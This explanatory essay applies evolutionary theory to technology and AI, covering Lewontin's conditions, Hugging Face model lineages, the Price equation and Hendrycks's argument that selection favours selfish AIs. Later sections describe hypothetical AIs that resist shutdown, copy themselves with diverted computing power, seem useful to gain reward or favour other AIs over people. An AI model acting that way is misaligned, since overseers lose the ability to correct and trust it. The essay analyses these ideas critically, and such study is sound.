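# Does evolution predict the future of humans and machines?

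## What does it mean to say that technology evolves?

To say that technology evolves is to claim that tools, machines and computer programs change over time in much the way that plants and animals do. Makers copy earlier designs, the copies differ from one another, and makers copy some designs more than others. Writers have proposed versions of this idea since the 1860s. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and use it to argue about whether machines will serve people, live alongside them or replace them. Most of their terms come from biology, where several have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

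### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is a change in a population that comes about because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies, with nobody choosing among them. The standard short account comes from the American biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which he later reworded. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the later wording, slightly amended, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). In paraphrase:

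1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
3. Differences in reproduction: members with different forms of the trait leave different numbers of offspring.

In 1970 Lewontin required reproductive success itself to be heritable for evolution by natural selection to occur. Godfrey-Smith uses height to explain why this requirement is too strong. If tall people have more children than short people, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many children people have.

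Lewontin concluded that selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources, though Darwin reached the idea of selection by thinking about overpopulation. Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria in a broth that holds more food than either can use. One strain divides faster, and its daughter cells inherit the speed. If the fast strain divides once a day and the slow one every two days, then ten days after starting with a single cell of each, the broth holds 1,024 fast cells and 32 slow ones, though no cell has harmed another or taken its food.

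The violin is an example of a technology with a long record. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin and its ancestors*, studied how the shape of an instrument's sound holes affects the power it radiates. Medieval fiddles had simple round holes, which lengthened over several centuries into the f-shape of the classical violin. Over two centuries in the workshops of Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri, f-holes grew roughly 30% longer, and the power radiated at the air resonance (the low pitch at which the air inside the body vibrates most strongly) rose by roughly 60%. This history fits the conditions well enough. Hole shapes varied, makers copied existing instruments, and the more powerful designs seem to have been copied more.

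That last step is inferred from the trend, since no record exists of why each maker chose each model. Nicholas Makris, one of the study's authors, argued in MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* that people must have been listening and picking the better instruments to copy, but he would not say whether they knew that the slender holes made those instruments better. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, which gives the sample as 470 violins, says the gradual pace of the change also counts against a sudden invention.

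Other parts of the violin changed without any such advantage. Makers also copied one another's outlines, but *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* describes much of the variation in outline as arbitrary and without effect on the sound. Sound-hole length is a good candidate for selection on acoustic power, but the curve of a corner is not, so anyone who applies the conditions to a technology has to apply them to each trait separately and not to the technology as a whole.

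Lewontin deliberately left genes out of the three conditions. He required only that offspring resemble their parents, and held that a population would evolve whether the resemblance passed through chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. The conditions do not require life either. Lewontin's evidence was a set of test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) with a copying enzyme and the raw materials for new strands, none of which is alive. Copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mixture that began with equal amounts would contain about 1,400 mutant strands for every original one after 41 minutes.

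One objection is that engineers change their designs on purpose, not at random, and can revive a forgotten idea from an archive, as the forum post *Machine Evolution* notes in listing where the analogy with biology fails. Godfrey-Smith answers that selection can also act on variants designed with a goal in mind, though it may then explain less of the result, because the designer's aim accounts for part of it. This qualification matters for AI, where the variants come from deliberate research.

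### Fitness, lineage and breeding

In biology, a variant's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it is expected to leave in a given environment. Comparing variants requires counting their descendants over the same period. Every bacterium in the example above leaves exactly two offspring when it divides, and the fast strain wins only because it divides sooner.

A variant's fitness depends on its environment, so a claim that it is fit should name the environment. In Spiegelman's test tubes, the resistant RNA had a large advantage while the inhibiting chemical was present. Without the chemical, both kinds of RNA doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage, although the molecule itself was the same.

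Fitness is a count, not a measure of worth, and it can rise with progress, decay or neither. Lewontin treats a tumour as a case of natural selection among cells. The cancerous cells divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out, and radiation or chemotherapy works by lowering their relative fitness. A variant can also spread without being better for anybody. The British biologist Richard Dawkins gives the example of "for the sake of auld lang syne", which most people now sing although Burns wrote "for auld lang syne" and the change does not improve the song. Dawkins guesses that the hissing "s" and hard "k" of "sake" carry across a crowded room, so newcomers pick up the wrong version.

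An AI lineage is a line of models that inherit weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or a training recipe from one another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, treats these lineages as competitors for computing power, capital and attention. In the paper, lineages multiply when developers deploy models or train one model to imitate another, which is called distillation.

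In artificial selection, a breeder decides which variants reproduce. In *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015), Dawkins describes a small program he wrote that shows the process in a very simple form. The screen displays a branching figure whose shape depends on nine numbers, surrounded by offspring whose numbers differ slightly. The user clicks on one of the offspring, which becomes the next parent, and after enough generations the figures look like insects or flowers. The program provides variation and heredity, but the user alone chooses which figures reproduce.

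The violin makers were closer to that user than to the broth, since they listened and chose. Boats may be selected without anyone choosing. The French philosopher Alain wrote in 1908 that every boat is a copy of another boat, and that the sea does the selecting, because a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and so never gets copied. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* finds it plausible that Polynesian explorers with better boats more often survived to pass their designs on. A review, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, reports signs of selection on the structure of canoes but cautions that they are difficult to tell apart from biases in what people prefer to copy.

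Biologists attach little theoretical importance to the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Godfrey-Smith notes that preference and choice play a key role in many cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved. The distinction matters much more for the future of people and machines, because it separates a process that somebody could steer from one that nobody is steering.

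### From Butler to Dawkins

The English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained a copy of the book soon after arriving in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animal and the vegetable. He wrote that the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks might one day die out as the great reptiles had. He also wrote that usefulness to man had done among machines what natural selection had done among plants and animals, though selection for usefulness is closer to breeding in the terms above.

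Butler concluded from this that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that over the ages humanity would become the inferior race. He thought humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us to survive, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and help produce new ones.

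That comfort lasts only as long as machines depend on people, and Butler saw how the dependence might end. Machines would need people to reproduce only until they developed "reproductive organs" of their own, which he thought remote but possible, since it would serve human interests. The letter, which is at least half satire, ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if this were impossible, our servitude had already begun. Researchers are still studying his guess about kindness. Lo and Zhao start from it and conclude that dependence can favour helpful machines only under certain conditions.

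Butler reasoned by analogy, and Dawkins gave the extension a general form. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that all life, wherever it exists, evolves through the differential survival of replicators, which are things that get copied and whose features affect how often they are copied. Genes are the familiar example, and Dawkins suggested that tunes, fashions and ideas are another kind, which he called "memes". He wrote that new replicators tend to take over and start an evolution of their own, which need not serve the old one. He was more modest about culture than his readers often were. In later notes he said he was not sure whether culture really has what Darwinian evolution needs, and that his main purpose had been to show that DNA need not be the only basis for such evolution.

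Generalised Darwinism is the usual name for this use of evolutionary theory outside biology. The AI Safety Book's teaching material applies it to AI, saying that AI development is likely to meet Lewontin's conditions and warning that the result will tend to be selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means spreading copies of oneself at the expense of others, and doesn't imply a motive. In the best-known argument of this kind, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 that competition among developers can favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gather resources.

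### Three claims in one

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and, over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He said this succession could turn out well or badly.

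Joined to Butler and Dawkins, the argument reaches its full strength: technology evolves as life does, worldwide competition selects for intelligence and command of resources, no authority stands above that competition, and so the outcome will arrive whatever anybody wants. Three separate claims are packed into it:

- Technology undergoes selection.
- Selection lets us predict the outcome for humans and machines.
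- The preferences of individuals carry no weight in that outcome.

Even if technology undergoes selection, the outcome could still be unpredictable. If Lewontin's conditions hold for a trait and nothing else interferes, the trait will change. But the direction and size of the change depend on the fitness of each variant, which depends on an environment that may itself be changing. Matthen and Ariew (2002) add that the everyday idea of fitness, an organism's overall competitive advantage, only ranks the competitors and cannot be used to predict the size of the change.

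Selection can also act in opposite directions at once. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Neurospora* whose abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) suppress the normal ones and take over. In another mould, *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle also spreads at the expense of the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould carrying only the mutant dies, so both kinds persist. An observer who knew only that faulty particles were displacing healthy ones could not have predicted which outcome would follow.

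The outcome might instead be predictable because preferences decide it. Anyone who knew that a user of Dawkins's program liked insects could have predicted that insects would emerge. Lo and Zhao include this possibility in a mathematical model in which people can choose to restore AI systems after a failure. If people favour the systems that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness, but only if they judge accurately enough which systems those are. The model's predictions therefore depend partly on what people do. Dawkins himself believed that replicators are powerful but denied that they must determine the outcome. He argued that people, unlike genes and memes, have foresight and can "sit down together" to plan for a long-term benefit that blind selection would miss.

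The claim about preferences has a weak reading, that one person's wishes count for little, and a strong one, that everyone's wishes would count for nothing even if pooled or organised. One violin buyer in 1700 could do almost nothing to change how the sound hole developed, but the tastes of all buyers and makers together may have shaped it. Sutton's remark to Patel that most people have little influence on who controls atom bombs or nation states supports the weak reading but does not establish the strong one.

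Sutton's forecast does not depend on natural selection. In the same interview, he described AI as the end of the age of replicators. In his account, people copy themselves in their children without understanding how intelligence works, but they design AI, and future AI systems may design their successors without copying. If he is right, machines could displace people without natural selection among the machines, so evidence that technology does not evolve would not refute his forecast.

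## Do technologies and AI models meet the conditions for natural selection?

Tools and machines meet Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in reproduction) only loosely. AI models meet the condition of heredity more exactly, because a computer can copy a model without error. But people also deliberately change designs between copies. How much selection can explain depends on how its effects compare with the effects of those changes.

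### Technology in general

The American historian George Basalla made the case for heredity in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact is modelled on something that already existed, even when popular memory credits a lone inventor. *Towards a unified science of cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Laland, 2005) repeats two of his examples. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 drew on a long line of Indian devices, and Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 borrowed many features from the steam engine.

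Mesoudi and colleagues cite Basalla's figure of 4.7 million patents issued in the United States since 1790 as evidence of variation. As evidence of selection, they cite archaeologists who have tracked one kind of artefact becoming common while its competitors became rare. Some technologies have died out completely in one place, as guns did in Japan and bone tools did in Tasmania. The patent count shows how many different things people invented, but not whether anyone copied them. Changes in how common an artefact is are closer to Darwin's process, but chance alone can also produce them, and Mesoudi and colleagues include such drift in their account of cultural change.

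In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that inventors create new technologies mainly by combining existing ones, so that each invention adds to the stock of parts for the next. One of his examples is the jet engine, which no series of small changes to a piston engine could produce. Its inventors combined compressors, turbines and combustion chambers. Basalla and Arthur agree that every invention has ancestors, but Arthur thinks an invention usually has several, from unrelated families.

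*Promiscuous Inventions* (Foster and Evans, 2019) argues that inventions with several parents cause trouble for researchers who borrow tree-building methods from biology, because those methods assume that information passes mostly from parent to offspring. Having several parents does not violate Lewontin's conditions (humans have two), but it makes success harder to attribute to any one parent. When a mobile phone sells well, its makers copy the camera, the radio and the touchscreen together.

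A study of cornets, small brass instruments similar to trumpets, shows how extensive borrowing can be. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who has collected cornets for decades, first drew their history as a tree, using 17 features of 36 instruments, and later replaced the tree with a network, according to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks. He and Ilya Tëmkin published the network, which covers 39 cornets, in *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007). They computed two trees and a network from the same data and added the network's cross-links to one of the trees. They then deleted any link that no feature supported in the other tree analysis.

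The cross-links represent makers copying one another. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the instrument, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers adopted the change almost immediately. Makers then put the new bell on cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve, so the innovation spread to a line that had branched off earlier. Old designs can also return, unlike extinct species. The Victorian cornet with a deep "shepherd's crook" bend nearly disappeared around 1900, apparently because the public wanted something that looked modern, but makers have since revived it.

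*Cornets* expresses doubt that others could repeat the procedure that produced the network. The exact pattern of links is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for borrowing and revival does not depend on the diagram, because the instruments survive.

### The objection about units and inheritance

In 1970 Lewontin explicitly allowed for evolution through culture, but he and the historian Joseph Fracchia were much more sceptical in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999). They objected that culture has no clear units to count and no known rules of inheritance. A human parent has a one-half chance of passing on a given copy of a gene to a child, so a biologist who knows the advantage that the gene confers can calculate how common it should become. But it is hard to say what the corresponding unit of a steam engine or a religion would be, or how many of a teacher's pupils will acquire it.

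Mesoudi and colleagues reply that Darwin developed his theory with little understanding of genes, so a theory of cultural evolution can also be developed before anyone identifies a cultural equivalent of the gene. They do not require culture to come in discrete units such as Dawkins's memes. *Culture does evolve*, a reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, argues that Darwinian theory can combine general laws with the history of particular cases, for cultures as well as for species.

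Some parts of culture also follow clearer rules of inheritance than others. *Phylomemetics* (Howe and Windram, 2011) compares scribes' copying of manuscripts to the replication of genes. Scribes made errors, later scribes copied them, and software written for genes can reconstruct which manuscript came from which. The paper adds that genes, like culture, sometimes pass sideways between lineages, so biologists also need networks to represent some genetic histories.

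Much of the objection still applies to prediction, despite these replies. Someone who learns a recipe by watching a cook rebuilds it from what they noticed and what they already know, rather than copying it line by line. They may change it in ways unrelated to how well the dish turned out. Without a rule for such changes, a researcher can describe how the recipe evolved but will struggle to forecast the next version.

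Part of this difficulty does not apply to AI models. A model's weights are stored as files that anyone with access can copy exactly, and developers often record which model they started from.

### Family trees of AI models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used those records to study 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download and modify. Developers who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of the model they began with. Laufer and colleagues collected the tags and joined each model to its parent. They distinguished four ways of making a derivative:

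- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory
- adapters, which are small sets of extra weights
- merges, which combine two or more models into one.

Differences in reproduction are easy to find in the family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. The IBM model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized versions and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, and one of those has far more descendants than the other. This family spans five generations, while some others on the site reach nearly 40.

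To see what models inherit, Laufer and colleagues looked only at fine-tuning, because quantized models and adapters seldom have offspring and merges would turn the trees into networks like the one for cornets. They measured similarity from each model's metadata, a list of labels such as its licence, its languages and the task it performs. They counted the terms in each list, gave rare terms more weight, and scored how closely any two lists matched, from 0 to 1. Five other measures, three of them based on the models' documentation pages, gave the same general pattern. None of the measures compared the models' weights or behaviour, so the "genes" in this study describe the models but don't determine how they work.

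The mutation rate here is the share of their combined values that parent and child do not have in common. If the parent lists English, French and German, and the child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of four languages, so the rate is 50%. A model has only one licence, so the rate for licences is 0% if parent and child have the same one and 100% if they do not. Across about 320,000 parent-child pairs, the average rate was 15% for licences and 23% for tasks.

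Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, as heredity requires. But siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each trait has a 10% chance of changing to a new value picked from a very large number of possibilities, a child will on average share 90% of its traits with its parent. Two siblings will share only about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), because a trait usually matches only if it stayed the same in both. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent if they tend to change in the same direction.

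Individual traits did change in consistent directions. Licences moved from restrictive and commercial ones towards permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent model's terms. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that fitted 84% of the changes, compared with about half if the changes had been random. Models that supported many languages gave rise to models that listed only English. Documentation became shorter, with the child's page about half as long as the parent's.

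Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits drive these trends. Some siblings may also look alike because the same program filled in their documentation. About 30% of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The records are also incomplete. Many related models carry no tag, and two sizes of the Qwen 1.5 model count as unrelated because the site lists each as a base model.

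Technologies and AI models differ most from organisms in how their variation arises. Mesoudi (2011) explains in *Cultural Evolution* that biologists call mutation blind because helpful mutations are no more likely to arise when an organism needs them than when it does not. Developers, however, fine-tune a model to do something in particular, so the variation is directed, meaning that new variants tend to arise in the direction someone wants. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can act on designed variants, and he treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree.

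### Individuals, offspring and generations

Anyone who wants to measure fitness in AI has to decide what to count. There are at least three reasonable choices.

| Individual | Offspring | One generation |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy of a model | Another running copy | Starting up a new copy |
| A set of weights | A fine-tuned, merged or distilled model | One round of modification |
| A developer's released version | The next version | One release cycle |

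Running copies of an AI model reproduce fastest. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. But if all those agents share the same weights, selection among them cannot change the weights, because the weights don't vary. The agents could still differ in their instructions or stored notes, and selection could act on those differences if later agents inherited them.

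Treating each set of weights as the unit of selection fits the Hugging Face data best. For large companies, released versions are a better unit, but heredity between them is looser because a company may train its next model from scratch. The new model then inherits data, code and methods but no weights, and some of the methods may come from a rival's published research.

The same change can count as a success or a failure depending on the unit of selection. When a company retires a model and moves every customer to the replacement, it stops copying the old weights, but its line of models may be growing faster than ever. A claim that selection favours a certain kind of AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit.

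The population of frontier models is also very small. Hugging Face holds well over a million models, but the most capable systems come from perhaps a dozen developers. Several of these developers keep their weights, data and code private, so outsiders cannot draw family trees for their systems as Laufer and colleagues did for open models.

Selection is weaker relative to chance in small populations. In the Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, members reproduce one at a time, and each new copy replaces a member picked at random. If one lineage among 1,000 is 5% fitter than the rest, its chance of eventually taking over the population is about 4.8%, compared with 0.1% if it had no advantage. Among ten lineages, the same advantage raises the chance only from 10% to about 12%. A failed funding round or the loss of a research team could easily matter more than a 5% advantage in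 such a small group. A large advantage would still matter a lot, since a lineage twice as fit as its nine rivals would take over about half the time.

### Weighing selection against redesign

The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides evolutionary change into two parts. One part comes from selection, because some members of the population leave more copies than others. The other comes from transmission, because the copies may differ from the originals. Let *z* be a member's score on some trait, *w* the number of copies it leaves, *W* the average of *w* over the population, and *d* the average difference between its copies' scores and its own. Then:

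change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × *d*) / *W*

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of copies and scores. It is positive if high scorers leave more copies than low scorers, and negative if they leave fewer. E(*w* × *d*) is the average of *w* × *d*, so changes in members that leave many copies count more.

Take two equally common types of AI model. One scores 0.8 on deference to users and leaves one copy. The other scores 0.4 and leaves three. The average score is 0.6, and the average number of copies is 2. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages:

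(1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / 2 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2

Dividing by 2 gives −0.1, so selection lowers average deference from 0.6 to 0.5. Averaging the four copies directly, one at 0.8 and three at 0.4, also gives 0.5.

If developers retrain every copy and raise its score by 0.15, the transmission part is +0.15 and the average rises to 0.65. The less deferential type has grown from half to three quarters of the population, yet the population is more deferential on average than it was at the start. Directed redesign can therefore outweigh even strong selection.

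In this example, retraining has to add more than 0.1 on average to outweigh selection. If developers retrained only half the copies of each type, the average would end at 0.575, below where it began. If retraining instead lowered every score by 0.15, it would add to the effect of selection and bring the average down to 0.35.

Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. If the two types kept the same copying rates for a second round, selection would lower the average by only 0.06, because the low-scoring type would already make up most of the population. Retraining does not depend on that variation.

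Laufer and colleagues measured changes between parent models and their derivatives, so the trends they found on Hugging Face belong to the transmission part of the equation. Measuring the selection part for licences would require comparing how many derivatives are made from models with permissive licences and from models with restrictive ones. Permissive licences could spread because developers switch to them, because models that carry them have more derivatives, or both.

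Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, whatever happens. It divides a past change into parts, but forecasting the next one requires already knowing how many copies each type will leave and how developers will alter them. The example also assumes that retraining costs nothing. If customers preferred less deferential models, a company that kept making its models more deferential might lose business until it stopped retraining them or closed. Selection among companies would then determine how much developers redesigned their models, and in which direction.

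## Why would selection favour machines over people?

A company can offset selection against deferential models by retraining them, as long as it can afford to keep doing so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to make such restraint too expensive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI gain on those that hand over fewer.
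2. AI systems differ, and the variants that leave more copies become more common.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits, and the mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not make AIs cooperate with people.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will lose control.

He considers this outcome likely, not certain, and labels the story he uses to illustrate it as speculative.

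### Competition and delegation

In that story, a company gives its AI detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants. After a year without trouble, the managers find it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign. Later they give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps people checking every decision pays more for the same work. Hendrycks compares such a rival to a clothing company that insists on using manual looms.

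In his military example, leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy takes that step. They may well accept that risk. The enemy faces the same choice, and if both sides each take an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%.

This step fails where delegation is unprofitable. Suppose handing a task to an AI saves a company $1 million a year but brings a 1% annual chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost the company $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the company delegates. If the law also makes it pay for harm to outsiders, raising the total cost to $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the company keeps its staff. But the accident rate will fall as AI becomes more reliable, so liability may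 only delay the change.

Hendrycks also appeals to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and the language models that followed are far more versatile, but their developers do not fully understand how they work. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the models became more selfish.

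### Which variants spread

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because their users want different things. Some users will tell an AI not to break the law, while less scrupulous ones will tell it not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices.

Since AIs can easily meet Lewontin's conditions, Hendrycks regards the strength of selection as the only open question. He expects strong selection if AIs vary widely, face intense competition and adapt quickly, and he imagines several generations of AIs passing within minutes. But strong selection is dangerous only if it spreads harmful traits.

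Hendrycks counts most choices by developers as natural selection, because a developer who picks the most competitive model is responding to competitive pressure. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper written in reply, disputes this and agrees with him only if AIs end up "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision.

### Selfishness without a motive

In evolution, altruism increases the propagation of others while reducing the individual's own, and selfishness does the opposite. Neither needs a motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

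Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to off-switches. Suppose two kinds of AI system are equally common at first. One is easy to shut down, and the other is so entangled in daily operations that shutting it down is a nuisance. If owners shut down 20% of the easy systems each year and 5% of the entangled ones, then after ten years about 11% of the easy systems and 60% of the entangled ones will still be running. Entangled systems will make up about 85% of those left, although nobody wanted this and no system tried to survive.

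Being useful also helps an AI spread. Hendrycks puts it first in his list of traits that selection might favour, and puts merely appearing useful second. He doubts that owners can reliably tell the two apart. If they could, selection would favour AIs that really helped them. But people train AIs by rewarding answers they believe to be true, so an AI that knows more than its trainers may get more reward for repeating their mistakes than for correcting them.

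### Why cooperation might leave people out

Animals do help one another, and sometimes give up a great deal to do so. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants tend the colony's larvae although they cannot reproduce. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that the same mechanisms would lead AIs to help one another rather than people.

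The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained help between relatives in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its kin can spread because the kin often carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. The remaining term, *r*, is relatedness. It measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population would be. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8.

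Suppose a gazelle that gives an alarm call loses 0.2 offspring on average, because a lion notices it, but saves 0.5 offspring among the animals nearby. If those animals are its full siblings, *r* × *b* is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours calling. If they are its cousins, *r* × *b* is only about 0.06, so selection favours slipping away quietly.

In a varied population of AIs, two exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection can favour one copy helping the other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. An AI and a person have a relatedness of zero, so kinship can't lead selection to favour help that involves any loss to the AI, however much the person would gain. Hendrycks's paper states this rule backwards, requiring the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain to be greater than their relatedness when it must be smaller, but the correct version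 supports the same conclusion about people.

Hamilton's rule gives less support to Hendrycks's idea that AIs would treat one another as kin. He relies on overall similarity, remarking that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, but Hamilton's *r* does not measure overall similarity. Male lions kill one another's cubs even though lions share nearly all their DNA. Likewise, kinship gives one company's AI lineage no reason to help a rival's. The rule predicts favouritism within lineages, not an alliance of all machines against people. Hendrycks himself warns that evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict with one another.

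Unrelated individuals can still cooperate through reciprocity. An animal may help another that is likely to return the favour, or may do so to gain a reputation that brings help from others. Hendrycks accepts that even selfish AIs might cooperate with people this way while people have something to offer. He thinks that will eventually stop being true, and compares people's position to that of ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because ravens have little to offer them.

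Suppose an AI spends 1 unit of resources helping a person, who in return does work that would take the AI 3 units to do itself. The AI gains 2 units. If it later learns to do that work with 0.5 units, it loses 0.5 units on each exchange. In lecture slides with the same title as his paper, Hendrycks (2024) says the incentive to trade with humans will disappear in a similar way.

Economists usually reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, because the stronger side's time may be worth more on other tasks. An AI that could do a person's work might still gain by paying the person to do it. But the pay might not cover the person's food and heating.

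Group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete less cooperative ones, would favour groups of humans and AIs over groups of AIs alone only if the humans contributed more than they used up. Hendrycks expects that they eventually won't, and compares including them to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which doesn't improve its verdicts.

Some people hope that wiser AIs would also be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that set out to maximise pleasure, for instance, might decide that machines could produce more of it with the space and energy that people use.

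### Competition for the same resources

Machines could also displace people without being selfish, by using resources that people need. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin set out an early version of this argument in *Artificial Life* (1991). They predicted that organisms designed by humans, but able to reproduce and evolve, would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years. They thought economic incentives made this unavoidable.

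Farmer and Belin suggested that any medium able to hold large amounts of information tends to produce patterns that spread by taking over its resources. Their main example was the computer virus, which can take up disk space and processing time that a computer's owner wants for something else. In 1988 a virus brought computers at many major American universities and national laboratories to a standstill.

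Energy, land and chips used for one purpose aren't available for another. Electricity that runs a data centre can't also heat a house, a field covered with its solar panels can't grow wheat, and a chip busy running one program can't run another. Hendrycks compares our possible future to the position of gorillas, which face extinction because human needs conflict with theirs, even though most people don't want to harm them.

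The severity of the conflict depends on growth rates. Suppose the world produces 100 units of energy a year, of which people use 60 and machines 40. If the machines' demand grows by 10% a year while supply stays fixed, they will need the entire supply by the tenth year. If supply grows by 5% a year, people will still have about 59 units after ten years, but none after twenty. People can keep their 60 units indefinitely only if supply grows at least as fast as the machines' demand.

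These figures apply only if the machines, or their owners, can always outbid everyone else. People who own the power stations, or can vote on how to share the electricity, could reserve 60 units for themselves and leave the machines to compete for the rest. The resource argument therefore depends on people losing economic and political power first.

Hendrycks thinks advanced AIs could act for themselves and eventually manage without people. He explains that this makes them different from cars, which have evolved without wiping people out, though they use plenty of land and fuel. Car designs are not agents, he says, and other evolving things, such as political parties, can't exist without people.

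Farmer and Belin expected humans to shape artificial organisms and their drives, at least at first, and did not claim that selection would make machines selfish. They thought the results would depend on what the organisms were for. They feared self-reproducing war machines that nobody could dismantle, but hoped peaceful designs might lead to beings wiser than we are. They also thought it natural that humanity would one day give way to new species. Hendrycks strongly rejects the idea that we should welcome being replaced because evolution tends that way. He argues that evolution is not the same as progress.

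### The difference from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek survival and power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it controls more steel and stays switched on. It would therefore have a reason to resist being shut down, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

That argument applies to a single AI with no rivals and no copies, provided it can plan. Hendrycks's argument requires a population whose members spread at different rates, but the members don't need to plan. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan, but it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both and become the fluke's next host.

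The two arguments can also lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a company replaces its customer-service model every six months with a modified version. Instrumental convergence suggests that each model has a reason to resist replacement, because it can't pursue its goal once replaced. But if customers prefer a company whose upgrades go smoothly, selection could favour a lineage whose models accept replacement. Hendrycks notes that hoarding power can reduce fitness, and that an AI might spread better by sharing its resources with its offspring or even sacrificing itself for them. He also thinks that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

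Natural selection and instrumental convergence are separate arguments for why an AI might become selfish, so refuting one would not refute the other. A forum poster writing about *The Selfish Machine* had always assumed that natural selection was the only way, or the most plausible one, that selfishness could arise. But instrumental convergence could also make an AI selfish, even one that had never competed with anything.

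### Models, agents and companies

Hendrycks begins with competing companies and armies, moves on to models that multiply, and ends with agents that behave selfishly. A trait that helps one of these spread can harm another. Suppose some of a company's AI agents divert 5% of its computing power to running extra copies of themselves. Those agents will become more common inside the company, but its costs will rise, and a rival whose agents don't do this can charge less. The mutant particles in the *Aspergillus* mould harm their host in the same way.

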